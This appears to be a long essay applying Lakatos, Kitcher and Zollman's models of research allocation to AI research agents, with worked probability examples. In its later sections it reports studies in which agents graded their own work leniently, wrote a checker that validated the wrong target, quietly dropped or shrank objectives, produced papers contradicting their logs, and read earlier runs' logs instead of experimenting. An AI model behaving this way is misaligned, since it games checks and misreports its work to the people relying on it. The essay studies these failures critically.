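| Does not believe it | Someone who extends a programme she thinks is probably false | Someone who has left it altogether |

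People often believe a programme's core without working on it. The philosopher Ernan McMullin observed in 1976 that a well-established theory may have little potential for development because most of its promise has already been borne out. Extending a programme one does not believe seems stranger, and Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, tries to explain why it can be reasonable.

His example is Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth from Madagascar. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. Ellie thinks the warning hypothesis is more likely, but few people are working on the new one, so she takes it up, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she does not believe it.

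Fleisher argues that a researcher can rationally endorse a claim she thinks is more likely false than true, although it would be irrational for her to believe it. Within her field, a researcher who endorses a claim is ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it and plans her research around it. She sticks with it despite serious counterevidence. She must not know that the claim is false, and she must aim to help the field's research go well.

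Critics object that asserting what one does not believe is insincere. *A Defense of Endorsement* replies that endorsement is not deceptive. That seems right among researchers who know the convention, but a journalist or funder who reads Ellie's papers may not know it.

Endorsement resembles what Lakatos asked of the workers in a programme. The negative heuristic forbids them to blame the core but does not require them to believe it. A researcher can therefore stop believing the core and keep extending the programme without breaking Lakatos's rules. She may continue because she is one of the few people with the right skills, or because she expects her results to outlast the core. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a theory of heat engines that treated heat as a fluid. Physicists later dropped the fluid, but they absorbed Carnot's theory into the programme that treats heat as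 the motion of particles (*After Kuhn*, NYU lecture slides).

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) doubted that the distinction between belief and pursuit could by itself justify working on the weaker of two theories. He argued that someone who wants true beliefs should work on the better-supported theory as well as believe it, since working on a false one will probably lead to more falsehoods. He thought working on the weaker theory is rational only when others are working on the stronger one.

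Kitcher considered this a kind of altruism and was wary of building it into the definition of individual rationality. Fleisher does build it in. He counts the difference a researcher's work would make to the field as an epistemic reason, one that concerns the search for knowledge, even though that difference is not evidence that her theory is true. On his view, Ellie can choose rationally without a prize or a belief in her hypothesis.

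If a thousand agents join a programme, each of its human researchers makes less difference there. On Fleisher's account, that is a reason to go elsewhere, even if the programme's core is as likely to be true as before. But he also holds that an endorsement should have inertia, meaning that a researcher should value it more once she has made it, so a small advantage elsewhere would not be enough to make her leave.

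### What staying costs

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought scientists should choose which hypotheses to examine on grounds of economy, by which he meant getting the most valuable knowledge for a given amount of money, time and energy. In 1903 he wrote that a test uses up all three, and with them the "ideas which might have been had for that time, energy, and money". Economists call this an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up.

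Opportunity cost is a reason to leave a programme that is still being extended. Suppose a researcher can expect one confirmed novel prediction every two years from her present programme and one every six months from its rival. Her programme is progressive by Lakatos's test, but for each year she stays, she can expect one and a half fewer confirmed predictions than if she had moved to the rival. Another thousand fixes from agents would change this only if they raised the rate at which her own work produces confirmed predictions. The same reason applies when the programme has no rival, since she could move to another subject.

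If a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would have told him, "I haven't time to make gold." But Peirce also thought an improbable hypothesis may deserve an early trial if it is easy to refute, so scientists should not always work on the likeliest one. A one-day test with a 2% chance of success yields 0.02 expected successes a day, eight times as many as a 200-day test with a 50% chance. This comparison weakens Kitcher's claim that someone working alone should pursue the better-supported theory.

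It is hard to estimate what a programme will yield, partly because a failure may mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. Wu (2026) models this in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, where a person divides effort among approaches to a problem without knowing how hard it is.

Suppose a research approach is equally likely to be good or bad, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. In a year's work, a good approach solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while a bad approach never works. The chance of success in the first year is 25%. If that year fails, the same approach has a 6% chance in the second. An untried approach has about a 20% chance, so the researcher should switch, but this is lower than the original 25% because the failure also makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

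### Dividing workers between two programmes

For a community, the question is how many workers each programme should have. Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. They all agree that one method is better, so they all use it. But only the other method could reveal this molecule's structure, so they never find it.

He described each method by a return function, which gives the chance that it succeeds with n workers. The simpler of his two functions is

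p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited labor and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. One way to read the formula is that the method can work at all with probability p, and that if it can, each worker independently misses the answer with probability e^(−k). All n workers then miss it with probability e^(−kn).

The same function can stand for two programmes with incompatible cores. Let N be the total number of workers, n of them on the old programme and the rest on its rival. Kitcher assumed that the two cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum

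p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

At the best split, moving a little labor from one programme to the other makes no difference, so each must gain equally from a little more:

p₁ k e^(−kn) = p₂ k e^(−k(N − n))

Cancelling k, taking logarithms and solving for n gives the formula in Kitcher's paper:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose p is 0.1 for the old programme and 0.6 for its rival, and k is 0.1 for both. With ten workers, n is (1 − 1.79)/0.2, or about −4, so nobody should work on the old programme. With 100 workers, n is (10 − 1.79)/0.2, so about 41 of them should work on it.

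| Workers | On the old programme | On the rival | Chance of success | Chance if all join the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | 41 | 59 | 70% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 491 | 509 | 70% | 60% |

The first worker on the rival adds 5.7 percentage points to the chance of success, but the nineteenth would add only 0.94. The first worker on the old programme would add 0.95, so the nineteenth worker should go there instead. After that, new workers should join the two programmes in turn.

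A community of ten should therefore abandon a programme that a community of 100 should keep, given the same evidence. Abundant labor weakens the case for abandoning any programme that has some chance of success. Musgrave replied to Feyerabend's dilemma that advice should go to the community. For the community of 100, that advice would be for 59 people to work on the rival and 41 on the old programme. Each has good reason to do so, even if all 100 think the rival more likely to be right.

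Kitcher's second function is S-shaped, so adding workers to a method helps little until it has a critical mass, and not at all once it has enough. If thirty workers are enough, a lone worker achieves only about 0.3% of what the thirty would. A community of thirty or fewer should therefore put everyone on the better method, while a community of more than sixty can give both methods all the workers they can use. Extra labor is again a reason to keep the old programme, but only if a large enough group stays on it.

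### When a worker costs more than he adds

The table also shows a limit to the argument for keeping old programmes. Going from 100 workers to 1,000 raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage point. Kitcher's formula still assigns the extra 900 workers because it treats the workforce as fixed in size and free of cost, though he recognised that its size is also a choice.

Suppose a success is worth $10 million. The first worker on the old programme is then worth about $95,000, and each later one about a tenth less than the one before. A funder should stop adding workers to a programme when the next one would cost more than he adds:

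| Cost of one worker | Workers on the old programme | Workers on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | 18 |
| $34,000 | 11 | 29 |
| $3,400 | 34 | 52 |

The middle row uses the earlier estimate for a year of an agent's work. At $100,000, the funder should abandon the old programme, but at $34,000 the funder should assign it eleven workers. Each further tenfold fall in price adds only 23 workers per programme, so cheap labor justifies funding many weak programmes but not giving any of them a huge workforce.

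If tests are the scarce resource, the calculation should count tests instead of workers. With the same values of p and k, a field that can run only ten tests should give all ten to the rival programme, however many agents are available. The old programme's supporters could keep working out its consequences, but they should get no telescope time.

The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, but less so for a hard core. When Kitcher turned from methods to theories, he assumed that a theory which overcomes all its anomalies is correct, an assumption he called "very optimistic". He concedes in a footnote that ingenuity might keep a false theory looking plausible. Agents could supply that ingenuity with little effort, so the assumption becomes harder to defend as research labor grows. Lakatos's demand for confirmed novel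 predictions offers some protection against such false theories.

Kitcher showed that selfish motives can help a community reach a good split between programmes. Suppose the first success earns a prize, and everyone working on the successful programme has an equal chance of winning it. A less crowded programme then offers each worker better odds. In the example with 100 workers, nine prize-seekers would end up on the old programme. That is far fewer than 41, but it raises the chance of success from 60% to about 66%. With only ten workers, none would join the old programme, which is also the best arrangement.

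A company that runs thousands of agents doesn't need prizes, because it can assign the agents to programmes directly. In this it resembles the "philosopher-monarch" whom Kitcher imagined directing all research. But the company may care more about its own chance of success than the whole field's, and if several companies each backed the more likely programme, they would repeat the chemists' mistake.

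### How fast to share results

A community can also lose a good programme by sharing results too quickly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who know the success rate of an old treatment and wonder whether a new one is better. They put the probability that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

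Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Researchers would see a result like this 40% of the time if the new treatment were better and 60% of the time if it were worse. When all four learn both results, the most hopeful researcher's probability that the new treatment is better falls from 66% to 46%, and the others' fall further. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so no further evidence about it arrives. Both trials go against the better treatment 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to 56%, and she would have run another trial.

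Zollman then simulated larger groups in which researchers see only the results of those they are linked to. In a cycle, each researcher has two neighbours. A wheel adds one researcher who is linked to everyone, and in a complete network all researchers see each other's results. Over 10,000 runs for each network and group size, researchers in cycles found the better treatment most often and those in complete networks least often, but complete networks were much faster. Among all possible networks of six researchers, those with fewer links tended to be slower and more reliable. Limited communication kept a run of unlucky results from discouraging everyone at once.

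The cycle's advantage over the complete network turned out to be fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with other settings. Zollman had given the treatments success rates of 50% and 50.1%. For groups of ten with 1,000 trials per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, complete networks reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and cycles 100%, but the cycles took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete networks took 20.

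Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when a problem is hard because there are few researchers, little data or a small difference to detect. Even then, they prefer stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing both options, or stricter standards for how much data settles a question. That advice suits hard cores, since agreeing not to blame the core is a form of stubbornness. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that keep scientists working on different theories can also stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful one.

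A programme's prospects can also change after a community has reached a view of it, as the prospects of Prout's programme did with research on radioactivity. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, point out that a community learns only slowly that conditions have changed if everyone takes the best current action. Fast communication makes this more likely. The models therefore give no simple rule about sharing, and Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between network structure and belief as "quite complex".

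### Copies that make the same mistakes

The result for 100 researchers looks reassuring for agents, who can share results almost instantly, but the simulated researchers get their results independently, and agents running on copies of one model may not. If two copies treat different patients, their luck will still be independent, but both might pick the same flawed design or misread the data in the same way. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, might well have repeated its mistake in the Epoch pilot experiment. Copies do behave differently from run to run, though, so their errors probably overlap only in part.

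In Zollman's example, the chance that both trials mislead rises from 16% to 28% if the correlation between their errors is one half, and to 40% if they share every error. The loss is greater in large groups. When the errors of n results all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. If ρ is 0.1, then 100 copies are worth about nine independent researchers, and 1,000 copies are still worth fewer than ten. A large group of copies could therefore be back in the range where Zollman found that sharing does harm.

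Limiting communication would do little about the shared part of the error. It works because bad luck affects only some researchers, whereas a shared mistake affects even copies that have never exchanged a message. Giving less weight to agreement among copies would help more. If the most hopeful researcher in Zollman's example knew that the second result repeated the error in her own, she would count the two as one, stay at 56% and run another trial.

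Copies may also start with the same opinions. Zollman's four researchers tried both treatments only because they disagreed. Four copies that all gave the new treatment a 49% chance of being better would never try it. At 51%, all four would try it, and a few unlucky results could make them all drop it. Kitcher opens his paper with a fable in which an experiment at noon on 23 April 1787 lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49 and every rational chemist changes sides at once. He called such a community badly run. Actual chemists weighed the evidence differently from one another, and a few were still trying to revive phlogiston in the 1790s.

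Even if all copies of a model favour the same programme, an operator can keep them from all working on it by assigning some to its rival. OpenAI split its agents in this way when it had some groups try to prove a claim and others try to disprove it. But this does not remove any blind spots the copies share.

Suppose that in the earlier example there is an even chance that the model has a blind spot that keeps it from finding the solution, whichever programme holds it. The maximum chance of success with any number of copies then falls from 70% to 35%. With hundreds of copies already on the rival programme, another adds practically nothing. A single worker with the same ability but without the blind spot, whether a person or a different model, would add almost three percentage points.

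## Whether an AI researcher can give up a hard core

Giving up a hard core can mean four things. After Michelson and Morley's experiment, a physicist could come to think the ether less likely to exist. He could stop working on it and study something else. He could try to refute it by showing that no reasonable version of it fits the observations. Or he could propose a physics that does without it, as Einstein did in 1905. A physicist can do some of these without doing the others. For example, he might still pursue a programme he no longer accepts, or refute a theory without having anything to put in its place.

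An AI agent could likewise manage some of these acts and fail at others. Agents have already lowered their belief in ordinary hypotheses, if belief means the probability an agent records and acts on. Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent lowered its belief in a textbook mechanism, but its software required it to record that probability, and no research programme depended on the mechanism. Before asking whether an agent could do the same with a hard core, we have to decide where an AI's hard core would be.

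### Instructions, training or architecture

In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) describe a research assistant, made of many cooperating agents, that drafts a paper in about 30 minutes for about $4. They also ask how Lakatos's scheme applies to language models. Such models may only be tools for existing programmes, but if they amount to a new one, its hard core is the assumption that statistical patterns in language can represent knowledge in a usable form. They suggest that this core could ultimately be defined as the model's embeddings of its training data, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text.

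In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey systems that predict how an environment will change, such as how a block will move when a robot pushes it. They instead treat the network's architecture and the kinds of pattern it favours as the hard core, and its learned parameters, which gradient descent adjusts after each error, as the protective belt. An advanced system would detect errors that persist through every adjustment and reorganise its own design. They write that most existing systems make only incremental updates.

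These proposals nearly contradict each other. A model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, so the Denario group's core is roughly Chu and colleagues' belt. Neither proposal fits Lakatos's definition well, because a hard core consists of claims about the world. An architecture contains no claims about planets, and the same network can work out the consequences of Newton's theory in one session and of Einstein's in the next. The people who build the models hold the assumption about language, and an agent does not defend that assumption when a planet strays from its predicted path.

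An instruction such as "Explain this orbit without changing Newton's laws" is a negative heuristic, and whoever gave it can withdraw it. Training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If almost every training text treats a claim as settled, a model may rely on that claim without being told to. The AI system Denario showed signs of this in a test on simulations of water between graphene sheets, where it sometimes seemed to rely on memorised information rather than the data it was given.

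An agent that never blames Newton's laws may therefore be obeying an order, following a habit from its training, or limited by an architecture that cannot express the alternative. Its behaviour alone does not show which. Changing the order and running the agent again could at least rule out the first explanation.

### Beliefs that survive contrary evidence

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required discovering something hidden, such as the wiring of a circuit or the metals dissolved in a sample. They tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two kinds of scaffold, the software that connects a model to its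 tools.

To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers took a balanced sample of the runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 code them in two passes. It first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, then linked related steps, such as evidence and the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for predefined patterns.

Suppose an agent thinks a sample contains silver because adding chloride produces a white solid. Lead does that too, but silver chloride dissolves in ammonia and lead chloride does not. After seeing the solid remain in ammonia, the agent ignores evidence if it still reports silver, but revises a belief after a refutation if it drops silver and considers lead.

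| Pattern | Share of coded runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Ignored some evidence | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These percentages are shares of runs, so a run in which the agent used nine results and ignored the tenth would count toward the 68%. Agents ignored evidence more often in procedural tasks (82%) than in hypothesis-testing tasks (60%), where ignoring it presumably does more harm. The 26% is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents had a hypothesis refuted, because an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise.

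The coding seems reasonably sound. On 25 runs that people also coded, the model's codes matched theirs 95.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. However, the model that did the coding was one of the three under study, and because it could code only what the agents wrote down, it would miss any result an agent used without mentioning it.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot repair these failures. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with some procedural tasks, but on the harder tasks agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

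That conclusion seems too strong, since both scaffolds were general-purpose loops and neither made the agent keep track of its beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry did, and it seemed to help their agent revise its hypotheses, though they had too few runs to settle the disagreement. The disagreement matters because a habit that a registry can correct is much less like a hard core than one that persists whatever the agent is told.

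None of these tasks challenged a hard core. An agent that wrongly insists on silver is defending a claim about one sample, and the chemistry behind the test is not in question. If agents often fail to drop such a claim, they will probably not drop a larger one unprompted, but agents that do drop it might still hold on to a larger one.

### Objectives dropped too soon

Newer models have a further problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, how someone could extend their published or forthcoming work. The scientists suggested 15 directions and listed the conditions a follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then attempted all 15, with no time limit and up to five rounds of revision.

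None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the paper did not match its code or its numbers contradicted the logs. The standard was strict enough that one missing file could disqualify a paper, and 128 lacked some required file or record. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check, though it was also the automated judge of all the papers.

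Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then wrote a checker that compared the results with its schedule instead of its plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent kept trusting it.

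In 34 attempts the agent noticed that it had missed an objective and gave up on it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method for modelling materials did worse than the existing one when fitted to all the data, and also missed the efficiency target. It tried many times to improve the method, then wrote the paper around these shortfalls. In 21 attempts the agent replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

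Agents can hold on to a claim for too long and abandon an objective too soon. This makes some sense, because both habits help them finish a paper faster, while checking a result strictly or starting again with a different method would delay it. Such an agent might well stop extending a programme, but for reasons that have little to do with the programme's record.

By Lakatos's standard, though, GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing wrong in that example. It tried the method and reported that it had failed. Lee and colleagues count this as a fault because a scientist had asked for a method that works. They acknowledge that narrowing a question can be reasonable in research, but their concern is whether agents can carry out a direction someone else has chosen.

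### What the literature leaves out

Models may have these habits because they learn science from published papers, which seldom describe abandoned work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a literature filtered for success cannot teach anyone when to drop a hypothesis. It cites simulated experiments by Ding and Li, in which language models extended known results but consistently missed the anomalies that called for abandoning a hypothesis. It also cites a 2016 study in which a model trained on data that included failed chemical syntheses chose conditions for new syntheses better than experienced chemists did.

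The paper shares two authors with the study of 25,000 runs, so the two sources are not fully independent. The claim is also slightly overstated, because many accounts of abandoned theories have been published, and any large model's training data includes material on phlogiston, the ether and probably Lakatos. The literature mostly lacks records of daily decisions, such as which line of work a laboratory quietly dropped and how bad the results had become by then. Agents' logs record many such decisions, and developers could train later models on them.

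Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues worry that agents trained on similar literature would produce "perpetual normal science", in which every paper extends the accepted theory and later models learn from those papers. They also describe the opposite possibility, that models will combine distant fields and unsettle accepted methods. Their tests of Denario support the worry more, since it had difficulty proposing new research questions.

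### Physics with other laws

A habit from training should show most clearly when a problem looks like one in a textbook but obeys different laws. In June 2026 researchers published tests of this kind for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One was set in an imaginary world where force equals mass times velocity, rather than mass times acceleration as in Newton's physics. A second used Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, called Decay World, changed the laws in four areas of physics. The models had to infer the rules, formulate them, make predictions and then review their own work, with a fresh session for each stage.

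The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. With so few trials, six passes are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 16% to 68%. The models' usual mistake in Decay World was to calculate the wrong ratio, because they had reverted to the relations of ordinary physics. They almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction.

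The first world makes this kind of slip easy to see. If force equals mass times velocity, a body under a constant force F for a time t travels

Ft / m

so pushing it for twice as long takes it twice as far. Under Newton's laws, a body that starts from rest travels

Ft² / 2m

which is four times as far. A model that answers "four times" is right that the body goes further, but it has gone back to Newton. A test of direction alone, of the kind Meehl complained about, would miss the mistake.

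Nobody had told the models to protect ordinary physics, so this looks like a core that comes from training. When a trial contained an earlier error, the models wrongly reported none in their own review at least two thirds of the time. But they can sometimes keep to an unfamiliar framework, as they did in the twelve passes. Physics students have similar trouble in the other direction, often answering questions about Newton's world as Aristotle might have.

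Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2026), also places agents in simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts when these were visible, instead of working out the rules from new experiments. This is a sensible way to get the answer, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have discovered the rules itself. Any test that uses a real discovery has the same problem, because the model has usually read the answer already.

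### Models that have read only old texts

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a way to avoid this problem: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The science writer Philip Ball discussed the proposal in *Nature*. The experiment would test whether a model can propose a new hard core. Current models seem to be worst at this, since they relied on known ideas in both TasteVal and Epoch AI's study.

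How much of the new hard core a model would have to develop itself depends on the cutoff date of its training texts. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so a model trained on his papers would start with much of the new core. A model trained only on texts from before 1905 would have to start from Lorentz's ether.

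Michael Hla has trained small models with cut-offs of this kind, the first on texts from before 1900. He reported that, when given descriptions of landmark experiments, this model sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but he thought it was too small to reason properly. *GPT-1905*, which he wrote under the name mhla, describes a companion model with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens (pieces of words) from books and newspapers published before 1905. Its training data include Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

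If such a model fails to find relativity, its small size is enough to explain the failure. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 8 × 10²⁰ operations for GPT-1905. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, some 25,000 times as many. The smaller model's successes are also hard to interpret, because someone who knows what Einstein found chooses which experiments to describe and judges which answers sound right.

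Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model by Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine, was trained only on English texts published before 1931. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes how the team tested its ability to program and compared it with a modern twin. Hassabis's test would need a twin of the same size as a control. If both models fail at chains of reasoning of a certain length, size is the likely cause. If only the old one fails, the cause is probably its training texts, although these also contain less mathematics and more scanning errors.

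Talkie cannot settle the question in that title, whether a model could have invented relativity, because English writers had been discussing the theory for more than a decade by 1930. The missing energy in beta decay would make a better test. Physicists had published the puzzle by then, but Pauli proposed the neutrino only in December 1930, in a private letter. One could ask Talkie whether it would give up the conservation of energy, as Bohr did, or suppose an unseen particle.

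Testers would first have to check that the collection contained no later text, a problem that Machine Heart also raises. Even a modern preface to an old book could contaminate it. Scaling up such a model may also be difficult, since a system as large as today's best would need far more text than people have digitised from before 1911. So far, these experiments show only that small models have not clearly proposed a new core, which leaves open whether AI can.

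### The proof against the 3SUM hypothesis

The best evidence that a model can overturn a belief held by experts comes from mathematics. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Standard methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and had used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either.

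In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of both hypotheses. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the first change would save less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method had no overhead. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, so even this small reduction refutes them completely.

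This counts against the idea that a model can only repeat the consensus in its training data. It is consistent with the view of Bisht and colleagues, who exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can detect a system's errors within seconds. It is less clear that the model gave up a hard core. Researchers had built a large body of work on the two hypotheses, as they would on a hard core, but nobody had agreed to protect them, and anyone who found a faster method would have published it at once. Duhem's problem hardly arises either, because when a correct proof contradicts a hypothesis, researchers cannot blame the contradiction on a telescope or a dust cloud.

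The model also performed only one of the four acts, refuting two claims. It had no programme to leave, and the proof does not offer a new general account of which problems are hard. Much of the old programme survives. In 2010, Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed that a faster method for any one of a group of problems, including all-pairs shortest paths, gives faster methods for the rest. Researchers can now use those theorems to find algorithms instead of ruling them out.

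Someone might now propose weaker hypotheses, as researchers did before, for instance that no method for 3SUM can get below an exponent of 1.9. The original hypothesis was that 3SUM needs on the order of n² steps, but in 2014 Allan Grønlund and Seth Pettie found a very slightly faster method. Researchers then relied on a version that allowed savings too small to change the exponent, and that version has now been refuted.

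A second retreat would be ad hoc₁ as a defence of the old belief, because the weaker hypothesis rules out less than its predecessor and predicts nothing new. The weaker hypothesis could still be a useful working assumption. It implies an exponent of at least 1.9 for any problem whose fast solution would give an equally fast one for 3SUM, which is nearly as discouraging as 2. The retreat would stop being ad hoc if someone had a reason to expect the improvements to end at a particular exponent, and that reason led to further results that others could check.

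### How readily people change their minds

Human scientists are a modest standard for comparison because they can be slow to give up a hard core. Djajadikerta notes that many physicists, including Michelson, continued to believe in the ether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 failed to detect it, and supposed that something was hiding its effects. Forty years later, Michelson admitted that he still clung to it a little.

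In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. Colleagues were hostile for years, and the chemist Linus Pauling never accepted the explanation that some solids are ordered without repeating. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in 2011. Bisht and colleagues use the case to argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern because it disagreed with the training data. They may be right, but most crystallographers of the time would have discarded it too.

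People also do badly on small problems. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and let them try other sets of three until they felt sure they knew it. The rule was simply that the numbers increase. Only six students (21%) were right the first time they announced a rule, and many of the others had mainly tried numbers that fitted their first guess. The tasks are too different to compare this figure with the agents' 26%, but it would be wrong to assume that people would have scored near 100% on the agents' task.

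Reluctance to give up a hard core has different causes in human scientists and AI agents. A scientist who abandons a programme may lose a reputation and skills that took decades to acquire. An agent has no career to protect, and its operator can start a new session in which it remembers none of its earlier commitments. However, every session and every copy of the agent has the same habits from training.

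A human field can change even if most of its members never change their minds, because a few of them disagree from the start. Agents may vary less in their views. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers were similar in meaning. Using models from several companies would therefore restore only some of the disagreement found in a human field.

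### Leaving an assigned programme

Suppose a company assigns an agent to a programme, and after a week of failed predictions the agent calculates odds of 1 to 20 that the core is true. The agent should lower its belief in the core whatever its instructions are, because being assigned to a programme is not evidence for its core. An order not to blame the core, like the negative heuristic, does not require the agent to believe the core or report favourably on it.

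Whether the agent should stop work is harder to say. In Kitcher's model with 100 workers, 41 should stay with a programme whose chance of success is a sixth of its rival's. An agent among those 41 that considered only the odds would leave, and so would its copies, which have the same evidence and habits. The company can see how all its agents are divided between programmes, but a single agent usually cannot. So an agent often has good reason to keep working and report what it has found.

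An AI agent told to keep Newton's laws can sometimes rationally stop defending them. If the company wants to know why a planet strays from its predicted orbit, and told the agent to keep the laws only because that seemed the quickest way to find out, more fixes may no longer serve the company's purpose. The agent can then stop, explain why, and propose another approach. If the company wants to know how far Newton's programme can go, a low chance that the next fix will work is no reason to stop. When the instructions leave the purpose unclear, asking takes very little effort.

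The company could also tell the agent in advance when to stop, for example once a sequential test puts the odds of guesswork at 20 to 1. An agent that stops then is carrying out its assignment, and people have made the decision to stop. The rule also protects against the habit Lee and colleagues observed of dropping an objective because it has become difficult.

All of this depends on the agent reporting accurately. It should report every fix it tried, every prediction that failed, and what result would raise the odds again. Since self-checking was lenient in 58 of 64 cases, a company would be unwise to accept the agent's summary without comparing it with the logs or having a different model do so.

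A postdoctoral researcher with the same doubts could resign and join a rival programme, but an agent that stops work joins a rival only if somebody assigns it to one. If the company ignores the reports, a thousand agents could go on extending a programme even though none of them would give its core better odds than 1 to 20.
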